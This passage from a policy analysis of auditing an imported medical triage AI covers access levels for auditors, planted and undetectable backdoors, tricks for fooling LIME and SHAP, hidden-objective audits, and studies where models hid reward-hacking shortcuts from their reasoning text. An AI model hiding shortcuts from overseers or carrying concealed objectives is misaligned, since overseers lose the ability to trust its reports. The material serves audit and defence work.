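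Providers fear for their secrets, but they also doubt that inspectors would learn much from further access. Lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. However, Kroll and colleagues, who had no product to protect, take a position close to Google's on source code alone.

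Some auditors also defend black-box work. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, read the paper hoping to learn what more she could do with deeper access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), she wrote that she was "not very impressed" and complained that academics were writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They like it because its results reflect how the system behaves, the tests don't depend on the model's inner design, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access.

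That last question seems to be the right one, and the answer depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### A question that needs no code

Suppose Sorrel gives the wrong urgency level to 20% of patients who speak Arvenia's main language and 25% of those who speak a minority language. The institute suspects a gap and has old cases whose correct urgency level it knows. How many of these cases must it run through Sorrel to detect the gap?

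It first has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it does exist. The normal distribution turns these choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of cases in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)²

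which is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100. The products in the middle measure how much each error rate varies by chance from sample to sample. The institute needs no code, weights or help from Orrin, only a working copy of Sorrel and 2,200 good records.

The institute may, however, struggle to get enough good records. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, and telling 20% from 22% would take about 6,500 cases per group. Studying rare patients also takes more records. If the institute cares only about people who needed immediate care, and they are 2% of visits, it would need records from about 55,000 visits in each language group to find 1,100 of them. A small country may not have that many. The institute should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average even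 if Sorrel treats every group alike.

The test would not explain the gap. The institute would also want to see the list of symptoms that Orrin's model returned in each case, so that it could tell whether the gap came from a misread sentence or a bad scoring rule. Tessel could supply those lists without showing its source code.

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs, and whether more queries or more computing power can make up for a lack of it. Their auditor was a small neural network they called a probe. They trained it on cases where they knew the right answer and tested it on new ones. The number of adjustable values in the probe represented the auditor's computing power.

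The researchers varied the probe's access in steps. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. At the next, it received the raw score or word probabilities behind the output. After that, it received the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers ran the experiment 64 times for every combination of access, queries and probe size, then drew curves through the combinations that did equally well. If a curve runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other.

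Their simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. They built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from a model's outputs.

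Goyal and colleagues next tested whether the probe could catch a cheating developer. When an auditor sends a query, the developer returns the model's response to a different input, one that is similar but produces the opposite prediction. The probe's score is the probability that it rates a manipulated response as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When the probe received only the prediction, it stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with all of these, the average was only about 0.7. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe received more than the prediction.

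This could matter to Arvenia because Orrin answers over the internet and could treat the institute's test account differently from the hospitals' accounts. But in the experiment the cheat passed on genuine internal values from the wrong input. A developer that invented values to fit the false answer would be harder to catch, and Goyal and colleagues accept that an auditor would then need a more sophisticated probe and many samples.

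For the last task, they used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights and a collection of transcripts in which some replies were lies. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer improved it by 0.01 or less.

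| Audit task | What helped most | Can more queries replace deeper access? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Queries and a larger probe | Almost entirely |
| Catching manipulated responses | Deeper access | No, since the prediction alone carries no signal |
| Detecting lies | One hidden layer | Partly: 3,000 transcripts without it scored 0.90, and 100 transcripts with it scored 0.92 |

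Combining one hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.98. How well transcripts could substitute for hidden layers also depended on the model. With the reply text alone, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model, and on Mistral's, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A fixed rule about access might therefore be too strict for one product and too lax for another.

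The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie two of the models were at chance. Sometimes more data or access made detection worse, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An institute that buys a lie detector should ask which kinds of lie its makers tested it on.

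These are early results, and two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs. The experiments did not vary access to training data or to the weights themselves, and a better method than the probe might reveal more with the same access. Still, Arvenia can use the results in negotiations. If Orrin refuses to open its model for a fairness audit, the institute can ask for a large number of free queries instead and lose very little. It could also reasonably ask for word probabilities, but Orrin may resist that too, because an evaluator can use them to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

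### Searching for a hidden objective

The auditor in those experiments always knew what to look for. It is harder to find out whether a model has an unwanted aim that nobody has described. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set teams this problem as a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

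This result is some of the best evidence that deep access helps auditors, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which part of the access mattered. If the team found the objective by reading the training data, an institute with an open-weight model and no data would be less able to find such an objective than the result suggests.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test, with results less favourable to white-box access. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and ran each combination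 of model and tools 16 times.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. The tools that examined activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but did little or nothing on most others. One of them, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

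One explanation is that the agent could not use its tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues on their own but still did not help the agent, which used them too little, lost the clues among irrelevant material, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools. None of these tools gave the agent the training data, so the study does not contradict the result of Marks and colleagues.

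Deep access is of limited value to a small institute without people who can use it. The winning tool, although labelled "black-box", needs a connection that accepts plain text without the chat format, which commercial services often don't offer. If the institute wants to use such methods on Orrin's model, Tessel's contract with Orrin has to provide for this kind of access.

### Faults that testing is unlikely to hit

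Some faults appear only on very rare inputs. Suppose one input in a billion makes Sorrel give a dangerous answer, and the institute runs a million random tests. The chance that at least one of them sets off the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000

or about 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the institute would need about three billion tests. At one test per second, that would take 95 years.

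If the fault is accidental, a patient is about as unlikely to encounter it on any one visit as a tester is in any one test. A planted fault, which security researchers call a backdoor, is worse because whoever planted it can trigger it at will. The trigger might be an odd phrase that no nurse would ever type. A reviewer has a fair chance of finding a backdoor in Tessel's source code, though Kroll and colleagues mention one that sat for years in Juniper's network security products despite expert review. A reviewer can't find a backdoor in Orrin's weights by looking for a suspicious line, because weights aren't lines of code.

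*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases an auditor cannot find a backdoor even with access to the weights. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then secretly sell customers instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

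One result shows that a dishonest firm can hide altered behavior in any model from an auditor who can only send queries. The firm adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the firm wants, and every other input gets the normal answer. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and cryptographers believe that is infeasible. Seeing some working triggers would not help anyone make new ones. The result does not guarantee that the change stays hidden from an auditor who can look inside the model.

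The result for auditors with full access covers two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Training for both starts by drawing random numbers. The dishonest firm uses the agreed training method and data, but draws the numbers from a source that only looks random. Even with the weights, the data and the random numbers, an auditor then has no efficient way to tell the model from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the networks, they are problems about finding a pattern hidden in noise. No fast way to solve them is known, but nobody has proved that none exists.

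So an auditor who finds no backdoor should not certify that there is none, at least when the firm that trained the model might be dishonest. The result does not show that anyone has planted such a fault in a commercial product, or that the full-access version works for large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave other training methods an open question. Ordinary audits are still useful. A model with this kind of backdoor behaves like one without a backdoor on normal inputs, so the institute's comparison of error rates between language groups would be just as accurate.

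*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the danger further, with a proof about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on such examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the process. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern. Defenders could recover the trigger rule when the attack succeeded, and failed only when the attack had failed too.

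The defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which the weights do not supply. These might come from an investigation after an attack. The proof also does not cover backdoors that someone plants through the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues did, or writes directly into the weights. The proof is therefore more reassuring about an outsider who slips mislabelled examples into Orrin's data than about Orrin itself.

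A buyer can also try to disarm a backdoor without finding it. One approach from the 2022 paper is to check the training itself, with the buyer supplying the random numbers or the firm proving that it drew them fairly. This is expensive, and it suits a firm like Orrin, which designs the training, less well than one that only rents out computers. Another approach is to add random noise to each input, which can drown out a small trigger. But the buyer has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some problems a defender can weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor, using only queries. Whether this is possible depends on the pattern of correct answers in the task, which the attacker does not control.

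Nobody has shown that triage is such a task. Arvenia's hospitals could add a cruder protection by writing a short program that alerts a doctor whenever a patient's oxygen level is below 90%, regardless of the triage level Sorrel assigns. The program would not catch every bad answer, but it would work even if someone had hidden something in Orrin's weights.

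## Explainability: what a system must be able to show about its outputs

One question on the Arvenian institute's list was what Sorrel can show a doctor who asks why a patient got a 4. This ability is usually called explainability. People use the word for at least four different things, so a ministry that asks only for an "explainable" system may get whichever is cheapest for the provider to supply.

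### Four meanings of "explainable"

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow. Many hospitals score patients on a chart that gives points for signs such as an abnormal pulse or a high temperature, and anyone who doubts the total can add up the points again. Tessel could build Sorrel's scoring step this way. Orrin's model has billions of weights, so nobody can follow it from input to output that way.

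When nobody can read a model, the provider can run a second program to estimate how much each input affected the output. This produces an after-the-fact explanation, for example that breathlessness raised the urgency a lot and age raised it a little. The model did not use this explanation to reach its answer, so the explanation can be wrong about how it did.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If Orrin's model does this, Tessel could show the text to the doctor, who would probably find it the easiest explanation to understand. But the model produces this text the same way it produces any other, and nothing guarantees that it mentions what determined the answer.

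Finally, some people call a system explainable if its logs let an investigator reconstruct an output months later. But a hospital could have complete logs from the night Sorrel gave a dying patient a score of 4 and still not know why Sorrel gave that score.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

Four articles of the EU AI Act are relevant to explainability: Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on information for deployers, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 86 on people affected by a decision.

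| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Provider | Logs |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | Provider | Provider's choice |
| 14 | Overseers can interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system | Provider | Provider's choice |
| 86 | An affected person gets a clear and meaningful explanation | Deployer | Not specified |

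The Act requires logs, but it does not require a readable model, a reasoning text or any particular method of explanation. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so Tessel could reply that Sorrel has no such ability. Tessel would still have to design Sorrel so that hospitals can interpret an output of 4, but the article does not specify how much they need to know to do so.

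Sorrel's nurses would be the overseers under Article 14. The provider must enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Explanations could make this bias worse, because a nurse who sees a 4 with sensible-looking reasons beside it may check less carefully than one who sees only the 4. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

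Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for triage systems, so Tessel has a good deal of freedom over whether to log the nurse's sentences.

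Even detailed logs may not show where things went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs typically cover system events such as inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. For example, if a nurse can see that a 4 is wrong but thinks she isn't allowed to change it, Sorrel's log will look normal.

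Article 86 gives patients the right to ask the deployer, here the hospital, to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital has to answer even though Tessel and Orrin hold most of the facts, so it needs a contract that requires them to supply those facts.

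The Omnibus postponed Articles 12 to 14 to December 2027 for systems like Sorrel, but it did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. According to the dates in Article 113, that right has applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much practical effect it has yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk also do not apply until December 2027.

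Consumer groups wanted the right to an explanation in Article 86. BEUC (2026) argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but says it is unlikely to have much practical effect, partly because an older right in EU privacy law already provides much of the same protection. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right.

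### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The older right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means.

A mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

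A company told a woman her score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had calculated the score. The company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied.

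CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also thought it should give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. CK had good reason to want a check, because the information she received showed that she had very good credit, yet she had actually been assessed as not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month.

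The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. They can demand to know, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had sent her, the company also had to explain the difference.

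The Court also held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. CK therefore has no automatic right to the formula, but the company cannot decide alone to withhold it. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

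This division of labour seems sensible, because the person gets an explanation she can use and an official bound to secrecy can see the material needed to check it. But the process was very slow, with more than five years between the first court ruling and the judgment.

Sorrel might fall outside this right, because the GDPR provisions concern decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a nurse can overrule Sorrel. But the company that produced CK's score did not make the final decision either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it. A patient could make the same argument if nurses accept nearly everything Sorrel suggests. Article 86 avoids the problem because it covers decisions that people make based on a system's output.

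### A Shapley calculation

One of the best-known methods for explaining a model's output after the fact uses Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. Explanation software uses it to divide the output among the model's inputs.

Suppose Tessel's code first computes an urgency score from 0 to 100 and then converts it into a level. An 80-year-old arrives with chest pain and gets a score of 50. To explain the score, the software also needs the scores Sorrel would have produced with less information. It replaces each fact it leaves out with values from typical patients.

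| Facts about this patient | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither age nor symptom | 10 |
| Age alone | 14 |
| Symptom alone | 30 |
| Both | 50 |

The patient's score is 40 points above the baseline of 10, and the method has to split those points between age and symptom. The difficulty is that the effect of each depends on which comes first. Adding age to the baseline raises the score by 4, but adding it after the symptom raises the score by 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

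age = ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 30) = 2 + 10 = 12

symptom = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 14) = 10 + 18 = 28

The contributions add up to 40, as they always must. With more factors, the method averages over every possible order. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, and 20 factors give more than a million, so the software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

The arithmetic is exact but easy to misread. A doctor might take "age contributed 12" to mean that a patient of typical age with the same chest pain would have scored 38. The table shows that she would have scored 30. Age and chest pain together add 16 points that neither adds alone, and the method assigns half of these to each. The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is probably a better explanation for a patient who wants to challenge a decision.

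The contributions also depend on the baseline. Suppose the software compares this patient only with other 80-year-olds. Leaving out her age now changes nothing, so the baseline is 14 and the symptom alone gives 50. Age contributes 0 and the symptom 36, although the patient and the model are the same as before. A provider could therefore hide how much Sorrel relies on age just by choosing a suitable comparison group.

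The numbers also don't show whether 50 was the right score. If Orrin's model misread the nurse's note and the patient had no chest pain, the explanation would still attribute 28 points to chest pain, and it would correctly describe what Tessel's code did.

### Could explanations replace source code?

Providers would usually rather hand over explanations than code, and there is a respectable argument that regulators should accept them:

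1. A regulator inspects a system to find out why it gives the outputs it does.
2. Explanations supply the reasons in a form that people can understand, which source code does not.
3. The explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what produced the output.
4. Explanations give away less of the provider's secrets than source code.
5. Therefore a regulator who can get explanations does not need the source code.

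The Court's ruling supports the claim about understanding, at least where the reader is a member of the public, because it held that handing over a formula does not count as explaining. Source code also reveals little about how a trained model decides cases, as Kroll and colleagues argued. The claim about secrecy is mostly right too, although a competitor who collected enough Shapley values could work out much of Tessel's scoring rule.

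The account of what a regulator wants is too narrow, because Arvenia's institute also needs to know whether Sorrel sends dates of birth to Corland and whether it has security flaws. No explanation of a 4 will reveal either. Explanations could therefore replace the code for only some of the institute's questions, and only if they are faithful.

### How faithful explanations are

A readable model is its own explanation, but explanations produced after the fact are less secure. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest firm could deceive two popular explanation tools. Both tools feed a model many altered versions of an input, and these often look unlike any real case. The researchers built models that detected the artificial inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them, while deciding real cases by a factor such as race. The tools often attributed the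 decisions to an irrelevant factor.

*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that manipulating the choice of baseline cases can make a sensitive factor look less important without any change to the model. Auditors can avoid this manipulation by choosing the baseline cases and running SHAP themselves. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents ways to detect a model that treats explanation tools' artificial inputs differently from real cases.

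These attacks need a dishonest provider, but a reasoning text can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, both now well out of date, did so in 25% and 39% of cases on average.

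Training can make the problem worse, as Google found by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines one small training run, not part of any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A penalty for reward hacking (getting a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

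Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

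Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty had made it stop mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may not be enough, since Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward ignores the reasoning text.

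This was one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reasoning texts are worth reading. The institute learns something important if Orrin's model writes that it ignored half of the nurse's note, but much less if the text contains no such statement.

Reasoning texts may also become less informative. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model can do some of its work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If so, an auditor who reads the text would see only part of what the model did.

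The institute can test whether an explanation is faithful using only queries. If an explanation attributes most of a score to age, the institute can submit the same patient with a different age and see whether the score changes. It can also add "the ambulance crew thought this could wait" to a hundred notes, pick out the cases where the level changes, and count how often the reasoning mentions the crew. Until someone has run tests like these, a regulator should treat an explanation as an unchecked statement by the provider, which is not an adequate substitute for access to the code.

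### What an importing country should add

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. Arvenia can write its own law or purchase contracts the same way, but it should not copy the EU's text unchanged.

Language is an obvious gap. Article 21 requires providers to give authorities documents in an official EU language that the authorities can easily understand. Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand but doesn't specify a language. Arvenia should specify the languages, including the minority language in which Sorrel may make more mistakes, and apply the rule to the explanations on the nurse's screen and those given to patients.

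Translation can add errors, so Sorrel should show each symptom beside the words it came from in the note. A nurse who wrote "no chest pain" and sees "chest pain" next to it can spot the mistake in any language, without understanding the model.

The EU's rules on logs do not reach Orrin's, because Article 21 and Article 26 cover only logs that the provider or the deployer controls. Arvenia can get around this by requiring Tessel's software to save a full record on a machine in Arvenia each time a nurse uses it:

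- the text that went to Orrin, and the list of symptoms that came back
- the version of Orrin's model and of Tessel's code
- the measurements, the score and the level
- what the nurse saw, and whether she changed the level

The list of symptoms matters because a language model may give a different answer to the same text the next day, so an investigator can't count on reproducing the original answer. If Orrin won't disclose its model's version, the record should at least show the date and time.

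The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short. A family may need longer than that to find out that software was involved in a death, so the hospital should keep the logs for at least as long as patients can sue. This raises a serious privacy concern because the logs would contain detailed medical notes, but hospitals already keep such notes for years, and the ministry can restrict who reads the logs.

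Arvenia should also adopt the Court's rule on secrecy. If Tessel refuses to explain a decision because the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it should have to show the material to a public body in Arvenia, which then decides what the patient may see. Tessel may well object to trusting a foreign authority with its scoring rule, and the objection would be reasonable if Arvenia's officials had no legal duty to keep it secret.

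## Trade secrets and the regulator's power to see code

If Arvenia's institute asks for Sorrel's source code, Tessel will probably reply that the code is a trade secret. That may well be true, but the institute could still be entitled to see the code. Trade-secret law mainly restrains thieves, disloyal employees and competitors, and it leaves governments considerable room to inspect what firms sell.

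### Which rights could stop an auditor

The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) requires member countries to protect computer programs by copyright as literary works, both as source code and in compiled form. Copyright does not extend to ideas or methods, so an inspector who reads the code in Tessel's office and notes how it scores patients does not infringe it. Loading the code onto the institute's machines makes a copy, which may need an exception in Arvenia's copyright law. TRIPS allows exceptions for special cases that don't interfere with normal sales or unreasonably harm the owner, and an inspection copy that nobody passes on should qualify. It is doubtful whether copyright covers Orrin's weights, since no person wrote them.

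Patents are even less of an obstacle, because the owner must publish how the invention works in return for temporary control over its use. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a brief on a planned South-East Asian digital trade agreement, points out that some machine learning may be too abstract to patent. Developers therefore often rely mainly on secrecy.

Contracts may cause more trouble. Orrin's terms could forbid customers to reverse engineer its model, and Tessel may have promised to keep whatever Orrin tells it confidential. Such promises commonly allow disclosure that the law requires, but an institute without legal powers cannot require it. Tessel could then truthfully reply that it would like to help but that doing so would break its contract with Orrin.

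### What trade-secret law forbids

Article 39 of TRIPS requires countries to let holders of secret information stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples. An inspector who reads code under a public safety law and keeps it confidential commits neither. A ministry that passed the code to a local competitor would be much harder to defend.

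The same article covers secret test data that governments require before approving drugs or farm chemicals with new ingredients. Governments must protect this data against "unfair commercial use". They must also keep it from the public, unless disclosure is necessary to protect people or they have taken steps to prevent such use.

That paragraph does not cover triage software, but it shows that the countries negotiating TRIPS expected governments to demand secrets from firms, and that they regulated what happens to the secrets afterwards rather than forbidding the demand. Exporters can fairly object that software firms get less explicit protection than drug makers, so a country that demands code ought to write a similar duty to protect it into its own law. Arvenia also shouldn't rely too heavily on Article 8 of TRIPS, which permits measures necessary to protect public health, because those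 measures must still comply with the rest of the agreement.

The EU's rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), are more explicit. The directive does not affect EU or national rules that require firms to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, and it treats acquiring a secret as lawful when such rules require or allow it. It creates no exclusive right to the information, so a rival may discover the same thing independently or, unless a contract forbids it, take apart a product it has lawfully bought. Authorities that receive secrets remain bound by their duties of confidentiality.

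"Union or national" presumably means the law of the EU and its members. Suppose Tessel were based in the EU and gave the institute some of Orrin's secrets because an Arvenian statute required it. Orrin might sue Tessel in an EU court and argue that the exception does not cover foreign statutes. Arvenia can reduce this risk by requiring Tessel to obtain Orrin's consent before the sale.

### Whether compelled disclosure takes property

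Some firms go further and argue that a trade secret is property, that forced disclosure destroys it, and that the government must therefore pay. The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when assessing competitors' applications. Monsanto said that the data had cost it more than $23 million and that the law took its property without compensation.

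The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Was disclosure or use a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | It could be |
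| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose data | No |

Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even for data submitted in the middle period, Monsanto could not block the law and had to seek compensation afterwards.

Trade secrets are property, but that does not support a general objection to inspection. The objection is stronger when a government intends to publish the secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a US appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then make public. The court did so even though the companies could have avoided the law by not selling in Massachusetts.

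Both disputes concerned what a government could do with secrets after receiving them. If Arvenia's inspectors read Sorrel's code and tell no one outside the institute, Tessel keeps nearly all of the code's value. American constitutional law doesn't bind Arvenia, but the cases suggest how to avoid a fair complaint. The ministry should announce the inspection rule before Tessel enters the market, promise confidentiality and keep the promise.

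### The order of access in the EU

EU lawmakers gave authorities the power to see source code, but only as a late step. The table also includes the European Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models.

| Article of the AI Act | Who asks | What they can obtain | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74(12) | National authority | Documentation; training, validation and testing data | Relevant and necessary for its tasks |
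| 74(13) | National authority | Source code of a high-risk system | Necessary to check compliance, and other checks exhausted or insufficient |
| 75(3) | National authority, through the AI Office | Information about the underlying model | Its own efforts to get the information have failed |
| 91 | Commission | Documents and answers from the model's developer | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Commission | Access to the model itself, including source code | Article 91 information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |

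Suppose hospitals in an EU country also use Sorrel, the high-risk rules have taken effect, and doctors suspect that Sorrel rates patients with sickle-cell disease as less urgent than they are. Under Article 74, the national market surveillance authority first asks Tessel for the technical file and the datasets, which Tessel can provide through remote access where appropriate. The authority finds that only 12 of the 60,000 test patients had the disease, and that the file mentions no special rule for these patients.

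Next, the authority tests the system. The EU's general law on product checks lets authorities buy products under a false name and reverse engineer them, and Article 74 allows them to do this remotely. The authority runs old cases in pairs that differ only in whether the nurse's note mentions sickle-cell disease. The system often rates the case with the disease one level less urgent, although Orrin's model has listed the symptoms correctly each time, so the cause must be somewhere in Tessel's code.

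Now the authority has good grounds for a reasoned request for the source code. It has to show that it needs the code to assess whether Sorrel meets the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management, and that audits and tests based on Tessel's data and documents have been exhausted or "proved insufficient". Tessel could object that a few thousand more tests would reveal the pattern. The authority can reply that tests show some cases where the level drops, but not every condition that causes it. The wording favours the authority, which does not have to try every conceivable test first.

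A request for code only to compare error rates between two language groups should fail, because the authority can measure those rates from outputs. A request based on a suspicion that Sorrel sends dates of birth to Corland is harder to judge, because it may mainly concern privacy law rather than the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The authority could argue that the suspicion concerns the management of risks to fundamental rights. A data protection authority, which has its own investigative powers, could probably justify the request more easily.

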